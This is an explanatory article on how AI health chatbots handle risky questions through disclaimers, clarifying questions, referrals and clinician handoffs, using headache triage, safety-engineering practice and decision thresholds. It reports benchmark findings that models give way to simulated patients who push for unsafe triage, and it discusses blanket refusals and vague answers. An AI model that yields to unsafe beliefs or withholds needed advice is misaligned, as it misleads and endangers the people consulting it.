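# When AI health assistants should stop, ask or hand over: disclaimers, clarifying questions and escalation to clinicians

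## Why health chatbots need a way to stop short of an answer

AI health assistants are chatbots that people ask about symptoms, test results, medicines and whether to see a doctor. Some companies build them only for health, but people mostly use general-purpose systems such as ChatGPT, or the AI summaries in web searches. Many health questions have a sound general answer. The answers to others depend on a fact about the person asking, which they have often left out, so an ordinary answer can do harm. A fallback is the protective response an assistant gives when an ordinary answer would be too risky. The assistant may warn about its limits, ask a clarifying question, tell the person to seek care, or pass the case to a clinician.

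### One headache, four possible answers

Suppose someone writes that they have had a bad headache since yesterday and take several medicines, and asks whether to see a doctor. The message is easy to understand, but it doesn't contain enough information for a good answer.

The person wants triage, which is a decision on how urgently they need care and where to get it. The usual levels are self-care at home, a routine visit, a visit within a day or two, and emergency care. The advice for the public on the *Headaches* page of Britain's National Health Service (NHS) follows nearly the same scale.

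| Level | NHS advice | Facts that put a headache here |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Self-care | Rest, water, paracetamol or ibuprofen | None of the facts below |
| Routine visit | See a GP (family doctor) | Headaches come regularly, or home treatment is not working |
| Visit within a day or two | Urgent GP appointment, or the NHS 111 advice line | Vomiting; eye problems; pain that coughing or bending brings on; jaw pain when eating |
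| Emergency | Call 999 or go to A&E (the hospital emergency department) | Sudden, extreme pain; a head injury in the last three months; weakness, confusion or a seizure; a stiff neck or very high temperature |

The message doesn't give enough information to tell which row applies. A fall from a ladder ten weeks ago would move the case from the top row to the bottom one, but the person may not connect it with the headache. Some facts need clarifying even after the person has mentioned them. For example, the NHS treats eye problems as urgent but loss of vision as an emergency.

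The risk also depends on which medicines the person takes, which "several medicines" doesn't specify. Secondary headaches are symptoms of something else, unlike primary headaches such as migraine, and *Diagnosing Secondary Headaches* includes "a substance or its withdrawal" among their recognised classes of cause. Painkillers are a common cause. *NÃO É PRIMÁRIA*, a paper on a Portuguese memory aid for headache warning signs, cites a Brazilian multicentre study in which 14.7% of headaches were secondary, most commonly because of medication overuse. For someone whose headaches come from overusing painkillers, the standard self-care advice to take one adds to the problem. Other medicines are a reason for more urgent care. The Danish Headache Society's *Reference programme* (2020) treats a headache with aura (passing disturbances of vision or sensation) that develops on birth control pills as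 a reason for further examination. If one of the medicines suppresses the immune system, an infection of the brain or its lining becomes a more serious possibility. *Headache Attributed to Infection* lists a history of immunosuppression among the most predictive signs of such an infection, along with fever, a stiff neck and an altered mental state.

*A knowledge-guided agentic framework for mitigating patient-context ambiguity in health queries* (2026) uses the term "patient-context ambiguity" for cases where the question is clear and the medical knowledge exists, but the right response depends on something about the patient that nobody has disclosed. More medical knowledge does not resolve this ambiguity, and the assistant cannot rely on users to volunteer the missing information. *What's Up, Doc?* (2025) observes from real conversations with chatbots that patients do not always know which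 details matter. In one of its examples, a user asks how to lower a laboratory value and only later mentions that a clinician had called the result genetic and not something to act on.

Clinicians' notes often leave out these facts too. *Headache in the Neurological Emergency Department* reviewed the notes of 1,020 people who came to a German university hospital with headache as their main complaint. A red flag is a symptom or fact that calls for urgent care regardless of other findings, and no note covered every red flag on the researchers' list. About half the notes mentioned a recent onset or a change in pattern, and none mentioned whether the pain had come on like a thunderclap. Some doctors surely asked and did not write the answer down. They could also see the patient, take a temperature and test for weakness, while a chatbot has only what the user types.

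Medical records can fill some of these gaps. OpenAI's *Launching Health in ChatGPT* (2026) describes a feature that lets US users link their records, so the assistant could look up which drugs a user means by "several medicines". But the company warns that a medicine may stay on the list after the person has stopped taking it, and a record wouldn't show how suddenly yesterday's pain began. Models are also getting better at detecting missing information. In OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (2026), physicians compared replies to representative health conversations and judged that GPT-5.5 Instant missed red flags, referrals and needed questions less often than older models or other physicians who wrote their own replies. This is an advance, but OpenAI is evaluating its own model, and the comparison covers the quality of written replies, not what patients did after reading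 them.

### Under-triage and over-triage

Advice can be too urgent or not urgent enough. Under-triage means advising less urgent care than the case needs, and it does harm by delaying treatment. If the headache comes from meningitis or a bleed, a person told to rest and take paracetamol for a day may miss the hours in which treatment works best.

An assistant can under-triage even when it has the relevant facts, because users may argue against its advice. *MedPRESS* (2026) tests whether language models stick to safe advice while a simulated patient pushes back over several turns. The models did worst on symptom triage. They went along with the unsafe belief in 55.5% of answers and gave way at least once in 91% of conversations. The failures fit a familiar human pattern in which a patient plays down a warning sign or wants to delay seeking care, and the other person doesn't object.

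Over-triage means advising more urgent care than the case needs. It costs money, takes time, fills emergency departments and leads to scans that find nothing. It also frightens people. In *How to use AI safely for your own healthcare* (Tanatarova, 2026), a dentist says some patients now arrive worried about extensive dental work because of how a chatbot interpreted a photo of their teeth.

How much over-triage is tolerable depends on how well the warning signs separate dangerous cases from harmless ones, and for headache they do so poorly. According to the Danish society, only about 3% of patients with red flags whom doctors examine in the emergency department turn out to have a secondary cause. Sending in the other 97% was not a mistake, since nobody could have identified them from home, and catching the 3% meant sending them all. How many harmless cases must be sent in to catch the dangerous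 ones is also uncertain. *Emergency MRI in acute dizziness and headache* notes that the sensitivity of these signs (the share of dangerous cases they catch) and especially their specificity (the share of harmless cases they leave alone) remain unclear because studies that follow patients over time are lacking.

So an assistant cannot solve the problem by always erring in one direction. Sending every headache to A&E would eliminate under-triage but make the advice worthless. Finding out more about the case reduces both under-triage and over-triage.

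### Who asks, and why

A large and growing number of people are exposed to these errors. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that more than 300 million people a week ask ChatGPT health questions, up from the 230 million it had reported a month earlier.

Independent surveys suggest that about a third of American adults use AI for health purposes. KFF (2026), a health policy research organisation, polled 1,343 adults in late February and early March 2026 and found that 32% had turned to AI for advice on physical or mental health in the past year. In a second poll that May, KFF (2026) found that 29% did so at least monthly, up from 17% two years before. *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health* (Kikuchi, Pasquini and Yam, 2026), a Pew Research Center survey of 3,488 adults in June 2026, found that 34% use chatbots for at least one of eight health purposes. The survey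 questions differed, so the small differences between these figures mean little.

Much of this use has nothing to do with triage. The 25 patients who kept diaries for four weeks in *More than Decision Support* (Cao, Ji and colleagues, 2026) also used language models for company, to prepare for appointments and to understand jargon. But a good part of the use is relevant to triage. In the Pew survey, a quarter of all adults used chatbots to work out what was causing symptoms, and 15% used them to help decide whether to go to a doctor. KFF's March figure for that decision was 16%.

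People's reasons for using health chatbots matter for the choice of fallback. In KFF's March poll, 65% of users called speed a major reason, followed by looking something up before deciding whether to see a provider (41%) and privacy (36%). "Ask your doctor" is hardest to act on for the roughly one in five who said they could not afford a provider and the similar share who had no regular provider or could not get an appointment. Among users under 30, that last share was 38%.

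Some users go without care after consulting AI. In the March poll, 58% of those who had asked AI about their physical health later followed up with a doctor or other provider. Raynes and Maese, in *Americans Turning to AI to Supplement Healthcare Visits*, report a Gallup survey from late 2025 in which 14% of recent users said AI advice had led them to skip a visit in the past 30 days. The article projects this to 14 million adults, but it also reports that only a quarter of adults, some 65 million people, had ever used AI for health. Since 14% of that group is about 9 million, the percentage is safer to use than the projection. It still counts both under-triage and skipped visits that the person never needed.

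### Four responses, and who acts next

A disclaimer is a statement about the assistant's limits, such as "I am not a doctor". In the headache case, it would usually appear above or below an ordinary answer about rest and fluids. The user then acts knowing no more about the headache than before, and the conversation still doesn't include the ladder, the sudden onset or the names of the medicines.

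An assistant asks a clarifying question when the answer could change its advice. "Did the pain reach its worst within a minute or so, or did it build up?" is a clarifying question, while "How are you feeling otherwise?" mostly is not. The assistant still has to give advice once the user replies. A person who puts the phone down before replying has received no guidance, and that person may be the one with the emergency. Most people seem willing to stay for a question or two. *Towards Better Health Conversations* (Webster, Virmani and colleagues, 2025) found across four studies with 163 participants that people valued being asked for context, even when it delayed the answer by several turns.

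Referral is advice to seek care, such as "book a GP appointment this week" or "call 999 now". The assistant does nothing further, so the user has to make the call, find the money, travel and explain everything again. If they do none of this, no clinician will know about the case. A conditional referral ties the advice to a stated fact, for example "if you have hit your head in the last three months, go to A&E now". The assistant can give this advice without knowing the fact, because the user can check whether it applies to them.

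A chatbot can refer someone to a clinician without having inquired carefully. In one conversation in *PersonaChatBench* (2026), which tests assistants on simulated users with different habits of talking, a chatbot told someone asking about a child to contact the paediatrician or pharmacist that day to confirm the treatment plan. The advice may have been right, but the chatbot gave it before learning several details of the child's history and exposures that might have changed whom to contact or how soon.

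In a handoff, a clinician receives the case and becomes responsible for the next step. For the headache, a nurse working with the service might receive the conversation so far, accept the case, and ring the person within the hour. Giving out the number of a nurse line is still a referral, because if the user never calls, nobody notices and nobody is at fault. Referral and handoff are the two forms of escalation, which means moving a case towards human care. A reply can also combine different responses. A good reply to the headache message might start with a conditional referral for the emergency signs and then ask which medicines the person takes.

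### Why a refusal is not automatically safe

A simpler policy is to decline all medical questions. This would prevent wrong advice, which developers have reason to care about, as OpenAI already faces lawsuits over what ChatGPT told people about their treatment and medicines. But current models seldom refuse. *HealMed* (2026) put 400 open-ended medical questions to four commercial models in each of nine languages and counted the replies that declined outright and offered nothing of substance. GPT-4o had the highest rate, 0.44% overall and 2% in Zulu. Gemini-3-Flash never refused. Refusals may be more common in live products, since these were benchmark questions and not messages from worried people, but a developer who wanted blanket refusal would now have to adopt it deliberately.

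A refusal still leaves the person with the headache. They may wait, guess and take another dose of whatever is in the cupboard, or ask elsewhere. Those who wait will often have no surgery to ring until morning, since seven in ten health conversations with ChatGPT in the US take place outside the hours of 8am to 5pm, according to OpenAI's *AI as a Healthcare Ally* (2026). The figure does not prove that people turn to the chatbot because clinics have closed, as those hours cover well under half of any day. For those who ask elsewhere, the alternatives are not obviously better. In KFF's May poll, 31% of US adults used social media for health information at least monthly, and only 36% of those who use it for health said they check what they find with a health professional most of the time or always.

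None of these surveys followed people after a refusal, so the number who wait, guess or go elsewhere is unknown. The argument against blanket refusal does not depend on that number. An assistant that refuses every question about headaches slightly inconveniences someone with a tension headache, but it also fails to tell someone whose pain came on instantly to call 999 immediately. It could have given that advice with no further information and almost no risk of harm.

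Vague answers have the same defect and are much more common. In *MedPRESS*, about a fifth of all answers were ambiguous, most often because they were noncommittal or never clearly rejected the unsafe belief, and such an answer can leave the patient feeling free to carry on. A model can be less vague without giving more bad advice. GPT-5.4-Mini gave ambiguous answers 3.5% of the time and agreed with the unsafe belief in 21.9%, the lowest rate of unsafe agreement in the test, while Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct was ambiguous 36.3% of the time and agreed in 34.7%.

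An assistant can still hold back the risky part of an answer and give the person something to do next. It might decline to say whether the person with the headache should stop one of their medicines, but tell them to ring a pharmacist today and list the signs that mean they need help sooner.

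## What safety-critical design teaches about warnings and takeovers

Engineers who build cars, aircraft and medical devices have long had to decide what a machine should do when it cannot carry on safely, how far to rely on warnings, and how to give control back to a person. Much of what they have learned applies to health chatbots. The main difference is that the illness continues whatever the chatbot does.

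### Safe states

A safe state is a condition that a system can enter when it cannot continue safely. For a self-driving car, it is usually a standstill. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), which governs the approval of fully automated vehicles, calls it a "minimal risk condition" and defines it as a stable, stopped state that reduces the risk of a crash. Some risk may remain, since a car stopped on a motorway is still in some danger. *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023), which covers systems that keep a car in its lane on motorway-type roads without the driver's help, requires the car to stop in the least risky place it can reach, and to stop in its own lane only if it cannot reach a better place.

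A system fails safe when it stops its task and enters a safe state. Some systems instead keep running with reduced function, such as an automated car that lowers its top speed in heavy rain. An aircraft has no safe state in mid-air, so its designers must keep enough of it working to land.

A chatbot is closer to the aircraft, because going silent does not help the person with the headache. The nearest thing to a safe state is for someone who can examine the patient to take over, and the chatbot cannot make that happen alone. Until then, reduced function is the better model, where the chatbot withholds only the risky part of its answer.

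*Designing for Doubt* (2026) proposes something similar for AI agents (systems that carry out tasks by themselves). Its "informed abstention" is a pause that begins when a specific precondition for the next action is missing, such as a required input or an authorisation. General low confidence does not trigger it. The pause blocks that action without ending the task, and the agent then asks for clarification, runs a limited check or hands over, and records why it paused. In the headache example, not knowing a medicine's name would block only advice about stopping that medicine. Waiting for an answer often does little harm in a software task, but it could be dangerous if the headache comes from a bleed in the brain.

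### The order of hazard controls

Safety engineers prefer to remove a hazard. If they cannot, they guard against it, and they rely on warnings only for the risk that remains. ISO 14971, the international standard on risk management for medical devices, includes this order. *Risk control in the third edition of ISO 14971*, from the British standards body BSI, gives examples of removal: single-use devices that nobody can reuse, electrical equipment whose live parts nobody can touch, and surfaces without sharp edges. Guards make harm less likely or less severe, such as a cut-out that stops a pump above a set dose.

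Information for the user is the last measure device manufacturers should turn to when reducing risk. Johner Institute's *Risk minimization*, written by a consultancy for device makers, gives the example of a pop-up warning that two prescribed medicines reinforce each other. It says that standards and laws fix the order in which manufacturers must try the measures, though warnings still count as a legitimate control. One reason for the order is that warnings demand more of people. A label against reusing a syringe works only if people read it and comply, while a syringe that cannot work twice prevents reuse even when a nurse is tired.

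The four chatbot responses fall in the lower part of this order.

| Response | Place in the order | What the protection depends on |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Disclaimer | Warning | The user notices it and works out what to do |
| Referral | Warning with an instruction | The user is willing and able to go |
| Clarifying question | Guard, if the assistant holds back the risky advice until it has the reply | The user answers, and answers correctly |
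| Handoff | Guard | A clinician accepts the case in time |

None of them removes the hazard. A developer could remove it for one kind of error by building an assistant that cannot recommend stopping a prescribed drug. But a person who consults a chatbot faces two hazards, bad advice and the illness, and the order of controls works best for hazards that the product creates. On a device maker's checklist, blanket refusal would look like the best control because it eliminates bad advice, but it would not help with the illness.

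The order is also a poor guide to which response to use in a given case. "Call 999 now" is only a warning with an instruction, but it is the right reply to a sudden, extreme headache because waiting for a clinician to accept a handoff would waste time. The order is more useful when a developer can choose which safeguard to rely on. If the assistant can ask which medicines a person takes, the developer should have it ask rather than just tell the person to be careful with medicines.

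### How a warning works, and how it fails

The standard account of warnings is the communication–human information processing (C-HIP) model. Conzola and Wogalter (2001) use it to organise research on workplace warnings in *A Communication–Human Information Processing (C–HIP) approach to warning effectiveness in the workplace*. In this model, a source sends a message through a channel to a receiver. The receiver has to notice the message, attend to it long enough to take it in, understand it, find it consistent enough with what they already believe, and feel motivated to comply. The process can stop at any stage. Wogalter (2002) adds that past experience and the character of the source and channel shape people's attitudes and motivation.

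Software designers have borrowed the model. A post in Communications of the ACM describes how Serge Egelman, then a doctoral student, applied it to computer security warnings, many of which were incomprehensible boxes that users simply swatted away. A chatbot's warning about a headache can fail at the same points:

- **Noticed.** The warning is the last line of a long reply, in the same type as the rest, and the user stops reading once the question seems answered.
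- **Understood.** "This is not medical advice" is plain English, but it names no danger and no action. "Seek care for a thunderclap headache" names both, and the user may not know what a thunderclap headache is.
- **Believed.** Several confident paragraphs on tension headaches come first, so a line about the assistant's limits contradicts the impression they have made. People also pay less attention to warnings about things that seem harmless, and a friendly chat seems harmless.
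- **Acted on.** The user accepts that they should see someone, but it is Saturday night, or they cannot afford a provider.

Losses compound across the four steps. If 80% of users pass each step, only 41% end up doing what the warning advises (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8). If every user noticed the warning, the figure would rise only to 51%, because the other three steps would still lose about half of them. These numbers are invented, and real steps are not independent, since someone who is already worried is more likely to pass all of them. But the example shows why bolder type alone achieves little.

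Under this model, a conditional referral should work better than a disclaimer because it names both a danger and what to do about it. Only experiments on AI health disclaimers and referrals can show how much better. The referral can still fail at the last step, because wording alone cannot get a person to the hospital.

### Habituation and alarm fatigue

A warning may become less effective with repetition because of habituation, the weakening of a response to a stimulus that keeps coming back. In hospitals, monitors and prescribing software produce alerts all day, and the resulting loss of attention among staff is called alarm fatigue, or alert fatigue for messages on a screen. The best figures come from prescribing software because it records an override each time a clinician sees an alert and goes ahead anyway.

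Poly, Islam and colleagues (2020), in *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, reviewed 23 studies and found that clinicians overrode between 46.2% and 96.2% of alerts. An override is often the right decision. Expert reviewers judged between 29.4% and 100% of overrides appropriate, depending on the study. The clinicians' most common reasons were that they would monitor the patient or that the patient had tolerated the drug before. For allergy alerts, at least 63.4% of overrides were appropriate, so most of those overridden alerts gave no good reason to change the prescription. For interactions between two drugs, the share ranged from 0% to 95%. All five studies that looked for harm linked inappropriate overrides to more adverse drug effects.

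Screening out trivial alerts doesn't by itself prevent frequent overrides. *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* examined drug-interaction alerts at primary care practices linked to two Harvard teaching hospitals. The practices had already screened the alerts to minimize unimportant ones, but clinicians still accepted only 40% of 24,849 alerts over three years. The researchers then examined 496 overrides by the 62 clinicians who overrode most often, and judged 68.2% appropriate. The rest exposed patients to dangers such as a sharp fall in blood pressure or damage to the heart. Because the sample came from the clinicians with the most overrides, it probably doesn't describe the average clinician.

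Override rates do not measure habituation directly, because a doctor who reads every alert and rejects each one for good reasons has the same rate as a doctor who has stopped reading them. Both cases call for fewer and more specific alerts. Poly and colleagues also recommend ranking alerts by potential harm, explaining why each one appears and giving a clear recommendation. They see promise in hard stops, which prescribers have to deal with before continuing, if hospitals use them sparingly.

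A disclaimer under every reply is a very unspecific alert. It appears whether the question is about sunscreen or chest pain, so it gives users no information about their own case. Similarly, if an assistant sends every user with a headache to A&E, users whose headaches turn out to be harmless will learn to ignore the advice. The hospital percentages don't apply directly to chatbots, though. A chatbot user sees far fewer warnings in a day than a prescriber does, which should slow habituation, but is also much less able to tell which warnings matter.

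### Automation bias

People can also trust a machine too much, going along with automated advice even when it is wrong. This tendency is called automation bias. One remedy is for the system to withhold advice that is likely to mislead. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025) tested this on clinicians making treatment decisions about acute respiratory failure. With ordinary AI assistance, the clinicians saw predictions for three conditions. Under selective prediction, the system withheld the potentially harmful ones, and the clinicians were told that it had abstained and decided those parts on their own. The researchers assumed that the system could already identify its harmful predictions, so the experiment tested only how people react when predictions are withheld.

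Withholding predictions reduced the harm from automation bias overall, but it also made clinicians more likely to undertreat, which in this illness may be worse than overtreating. *OmniMed-Jev* (2026) summarises this result from Jabbour and colleagues (2025) more starkly, reporting that clinicians who were told a model had abstained missed more diagnoses and treatments than clinicians with no model. By this account, deferring to a human replaces some errors with others.

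One possible explanation is that people take silence as an all-clear. If trained clinicians do this, patients may well do it too. So an assistant that won't say whether a headache could be a bleed should add that it has not ruled one out, and name the signs that would make one likely. A clinician who receives a case from a chatbot may also assume a bleed has been ruled out if the summary doesn't mention one.

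### Takeover requests in automated driving

The closest engineering parallel to a handoff is the takeover request in conditionally automated driving. The car does all the driving on certain roads, and the driver may watch a film but must take over when the car signals that it has reached its limits. UN Regulation No. 157 sets the requirements for this takeover at speeds up to 130 km/h.

The car must first confirm that the driver is available to take over. It counts the driver as available only if at least two signs, such as blinking, a deliberate head movement or use of the controls, have shown this in the last 30 seconds. Otherwise it warns the driver, and it issues a takeover request no later than 15 seconds after the warning starts. For an event known in advance, such as the motorway exit, the car must issue the request early enough to stop before the exit if the driver does nothing. For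 an unexpected event, such as a load falling from a lorry, it must issue the request as soon as it detects the event.

After the request, the car keeps driving but switches off any film playing on its built-in screens. Within four seconds it must make the request more insistent. If the driver still has not responded, the car starts a "minimum risk manoeuvre", but it must wait at least ten seconds after the request unless it has a severe fault. It turns on its hazard lights, brakes fairly gently and comes to a stop. At 130 km/h, a car covers about 360 metres in those ten seconds.

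The lead time drivers need is hard to determine. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2025), a review of 100 articles, cites an analysis of 520 takeover cases from the literature. The mean time to a driver's first conscious input was 2.72 seconds, but study means ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving* (Wang and Zhou, 2026) cites a study in which takeovers without time pressure took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds. A car that allowed only the average time would give many drivers too little time to take over safely.

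Giving drivers more warning helps only up to a point. Experiments often allow seven seconds, but drivers given that long had a poor grasp of the situation around them. The studies that Liang and colleagues tabulate recommend between 5 and 15 seconds. With a much longer lead, drivers may take the request for a false alarm and ignore it. The reviewers therefore propose predicting how long each driver will need in a given situation and adding a buffer. In the studies they compared, the buffer averaged 6 seconds, added to a takeover time of 2.65 seconds, so most of the lead time was meant to help the driver perform well after first touching the wheel.

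A driver who has been watching a film has lost situation awareness, the knowledge of what is around the car and what is about to happen. In the studies that *Multidimensional Assessment of Takeover Performance in Conditionally Automated Driving* (2025) brings together, drivers with better awareness got their hands back on the wheel sooner, but they did not always take over faster in complex situations or drive better afterwards. Mental load and stress affected the quality of the takeover more than awareness did.

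The danger does not end when the human takes control. Wang and Zhou collected 16,446 takeovers on real roads from 364 drivers using partial automation, in which the driver is supposed to watch the road throughout and may take over without being asked. In 2,031 cases, the car was still closing on the vehicle ahead when the system switched off. In 78.5% of these, the shortest time to collision, calculated at current speeds, was lower in the five seconds after the switch-off than in the five seconds before. Where the driver braked, the average time to collision was shortest about 1.2 seconds after the switch-off. The drivers did not necessarily make things worse, since the gap was already shrinking and braking takes time to work. But someone looking up from a film would be less prepared to take over than these drivers, who were meant to be watching the road.

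### What carries over to a clinician handoff

Several features of takeover design apply to a chatbot that passes a case to a clinician. The assistant should check that a clinician is available before telling the user that one will take over. It should keep working until the clinician accepts, and take some other action if nobody accepts within a time limit. It should send the case early enough for the clinician to read it, but not send cases so often or for such minor reasons that clinicians start to ignore the requests. A good summary helps, but a clinician with thirty other cases waiting may still handle this one badly, as drivers under mental load handle takeovers badly.

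Responsibility also needs to be clear. *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted*, from the international motoring federation (FIA), argues that responsibility should not pass to the user while the automated system is driving, and that the role of the "fallback user" must be plain. A chatbot would leave responsibility similarly unclear if it wrote "a nurse will look at this" when no nurse had agreed to. The FIA was commenting on the first global rules for systems that do all the driving, which a UN forum approved in June, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). Not all of the rules are in force. Draft Regulation No. 185 on automated driving counts as adopted unless more than a fifth of the participating countries object within six months of late July, according to a United Nations notice (2026).

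Handing a case to a clinician also differs from handing control to a driver in other ways. A driver is already in the car, can see the road, and will be hurt if the takeover fails, whereas a clinician is somewhere else, sees only what the user typed and the assistant passed on, and has other patients. Understanding the case takes minutes of questions and perhaps an examination, so lead times from driving don't show how much time a clinician needs. The handoff also involves a third person, the patient, who may close the app, fall asleep or get worse while the case sits in a queue. But the patient can take their own temperature or ring 999 without waiting for anyone, while a passenger in a moving car mostly cannot act.

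The car and the chatbot differ most when nobody responds to a request to take over. The car can stop and flash its lights. The chatbot can only go back to referral, which means telling the user that no clinician has taken the case, where to go instead, and which signs mean they should go at once. That referral is again only a warning, and it reaches someone who thought help was on the way, so the assistant should give the emergency signs before it starts the handoff.

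## Deciding when to fall back: danger, uncertainty and missing information

A trigger is the signal or rule that starts a fallback. Without one, an assistant would have to list emergency signs, ask questions and offer a nurse in every conversation, and users would soon stop reading. Three conditions can justify a fallback: the case is dangerous, the model's answer is uncertain, or the user has left out a fact the answer depends on. These conditions often occur together, but each needs its own detector and response.

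### Danger, uncertainty and missing facts can occur separately

Suppose a woman of 58 writes that an hour ago she had the worst headache of her life, that it peaked within seconds, and that her neck is now stiff. The case is dangerous, but she has included everything that matters, and a good model will be sure that she should call 999. An assistant that fell back only when it was unsure would give her an ordinary answer, perhaps with four paragraphs on causes before the advice to call.

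A model can also be confident that a dangerous case is harmless. If it gives a 95% chance of a tension headache and a 5% chance of a bleed, tension headache is probably the right diagnosis, but the 5% chance of a bleed is more than enough reason to go to hospital.

A model can be uncertain even when there is little danger. Suppose someone asks which of two plain moisturisers works better for a rare, harmless skin condition that their dermatologist has diagnosed. They have described it fully, but the model's training data contained too little about the condition, and the model gives a different answer each time. It should tell the user this, look the answer up if it can, or suggest asking the dermatologist at the next visit.

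A missing fact can matter even when the case is mild and the model has the relevant medical knowledge. For example, the answer to "Should I take my new tablet with food?" depends on the tablet. The answer is well known for each common tablet, and for most of them a mistake would cause an upset stomach at worst. The assistant only needs to ask which tablet it is, and referring the person to a doctor or warning them about the limits of AI would be unnecessary.

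### When the risk is high enough to escalate

Decision theory offers a rule for the danger trigger. Call the probability of an emergency p. Let M be the cost of a miss, meaning how much worse things turn out when someone with an emergency stays at home than when they get care. Let F be the cost of a false alarm: the trip, the money, the fright and the place in the queue. An assistant that escalates incurs F whenever there is no emergency, so its average cost is (1 − p)F. An assistant that does not escalate incurs M whenever there is one, so its average cost is pM. Escalating is the cheaper choice when

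pM > (1 − p)F, that is, when p > F / (M + F).

If a miss is 49 times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold is 1/(49 + 1), or 2%.

Medicine has had this rule for decades. Pauker and Kassirer worked out in *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980) when a doctor should treat a patient whose diagnosis is uncertain. *The threshold model revisited* (Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues, 2018) gives the basic threshold as 1/(1 + B/H), where B is the net benefit of treating someone who has the disease and H is the net harm of treating someone who does not. This is the same formula, with B in place of M and H in place of F. Clinicians have not widely adopted the threshold model, partly because its thresholds often look implausibly far from those they use in practice.

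Few people could put a number on M or F, but their choices imply a ratio. *Extensions to decision curve analysis, a novel method for evaluating diagnostic tests* gives the example of a man who would have a biopsy only if his risk of prostate cancer were at least 20%. He is treating a missed cancer as four times as bad as an unnecessary biopsy. In general, a threshold of p equates one miss with (1 − p)/p false alarms, which is 49 at a threshold of 2% and nine at 10%. *A Parsimonious Machine Learning Model for Predicting Invasive Coronary Angiography Referral* uses this conversion for heart patients. So a developer can start by asking clinicians and patients how many people they would send to hospital needlessly to avoid leaving one emergency at home.

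The threshold will vary from person to person. Djulbegovic and colleagues add a weight for how much a patient minds the harms of treatment compared with those of the disease. For someone who must pay for the ambulance, F is larger and the threshold is higher. A developer might reasonably refuse to adjust for this, since it would mean telling poorer users to wait longer with the same symptoms.

Djulbegovic and colleagues also warn against counting an outcome twice, once in the probability and again in the harm, a mistake a chatbot developer could easily make. If "emergency" means a case that will end badly without care, M is the full harm of that outcome. If it means a diagnosis such as meningitis, which sometimes ends well even without care, M has to be an average over the good and bad outcomes.

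So far the rule allows only two choices. Pauker and Kassirer included a third, testing first, and derived two thresholds. The doctor withholds treatment below the lower one, treats at once above the upper one, and tests in between. For a chatbot, the test is a clarifying question. Suppose a question detects emergencies with 90% sensitivity and 80% specificity, and asking it does a tenth as much harm as a false alarm. The average harm from asking is 0.1F for the question, plus 49F for each of the 10% of emergencies it misses, plus F for each of the 20% of harmless cases it wrongly sends in. On these invented numbers, the assistant should reassure the user when p is below about 0.7%, ask between 0.7% and 12%, and escalate immediately above 12%.

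At a probability of 2%, where reassuring and escalating are equally good, asking is much better than either, with an average loss of 0.39F compared with 0.98F. The upper threshold is lower if delay is dangerous, because a person with a bleed may never reply.

### False alarms when emergencies are rare

Even a good detector raises mostly false alarms when few users have an emergency. If 20 of 1,000 users have one, a detector with the same 90% sensitivity and 80% specificity will correctly flag about 18 of them and falsely flag about 196 other users.

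| | Emergency | No emergency | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Assistant escalates | 18 | 196 | 214 |
| Assistant does not escalate | 2 | 784 | 786 |
| Total | 20 | 980 | 1,000 |

The detector catches 18 emergencies, misses 2 and raises 196 false alarms. Only 8.4% of the people it sends to care need to go, but sending them is still right under the threshold rule because their risk is well above 2%. Not sending the rest is also right, because their risk is only 0.25%. With M at 49 times F, the detector's errors total 294F (2 × 49F + 196F), compared with 980F for sending either everybody or nobody.

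A detector that works well in one setting can be wrong for another. Among people who chat about sleep, diets and test results, perhaps only 2 in 1,000 have an emergency. In a group of 1,000, the same detector would catch about 2 emergencies and raise about 200 false alarms, so only 0.9% of the people it flagged would need urgent care. That is below the 2% threshold, so an alarm alone would justify asking a clarifying question but no longer justify a trip to A&E.

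### How to check a probability

The threshold rule depends on accurate probabilities. If a model gives a 1% risk to a group of users of whom 3% have an emergency, it will leave all of them at home. Calibration is how closely stated probabilities match how often the events occur, and researchers mostly measure it in two ways.

The Brier score is the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. A forecast of 90% scores 0.01 if the event happens and 0.81 if it doesn't. Lower is better, and a forecaster who always answers 50% scores 0.25. The score improves when forecasts are better calibrated and when they better separate cases where the event happens from cases where it doesn't.

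Expected calibration error measures only calibration. Researchers sort a model's answers into bins by stated confidence, compare the average confidence in each bin with the share of correct answers, and average the gaps, giving more weight to bins with more answers. If a model gives 100 answers with 90% confidence and 80 are right, the gap is 10 percentage points, or 0.10.

Both measures can make a useless detector look good when emergencies are rare. In the example of 1,000 users, a program that gives everyone a 2% risk without reading any messages has a calibration error of zero. Its Brier score is 0.0196, close to the 0.0200 of a program that gives everyone a 0% risk. Researchers also tend to calculate calibration error with ten equal bins, which puts every risk below 10% in the same bin, so the result can't show whether a model distinguishes 1% from 3%. Developers therefore also need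 counts of misses and false alarms.

### Detecting danger and uncertainty

Red-flag rules are the simplest way to detect danger. A developer lists the red flags, such as sudden weakness on one side, and the assistant escalates whenever one appears. These rules are easy to inspect and do not depend on the model's confidence. But a rule that matches words will miss "my arm's gone funny", and no rule can respond to a fall that the user has not mentioned. Rules also cause many false alarms. The Danish Headache Society puts the share of red-flag headaches with a secondary cause at 3%, which is only just above a 2% threshold even if every one of those causes is urgent.

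The easiest way to detect a model's uncertainty is to ask it how sure it is. In *Calibration of Self-Reported Confidence and Accuracy of Large Language Models*, Boie, Reis and colleagues (2026) gave six models 2,000 multiple-choice questions, 100 from each of 20 medical specialties, and asked each model to rate its confidence in its answers from 0 to 100. GPT-5 was the most accurate, with 91.1% of answers correct and a calibration error of 0.063. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the lowest calibration error, 0.060. Gemini 2.5 was second in accuracy but overconfident, with an error of 0.094. The average error also varied by subject, from 0.041 for questions about skin to 0.141 for social and preventive medicine.

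A gap of six percentage points is small enough for picking out unreliable answers. But it is three times the size of a 2% threshold, so stated confidence is too coarse to decide who goes to hospital. Stated confidence also measures whether an answer is right, not whether the patient is in danger. Boie and colleagues point out that there is no ideal cut-off, because a stricter one holds back more correct answers along with the wrong ones.

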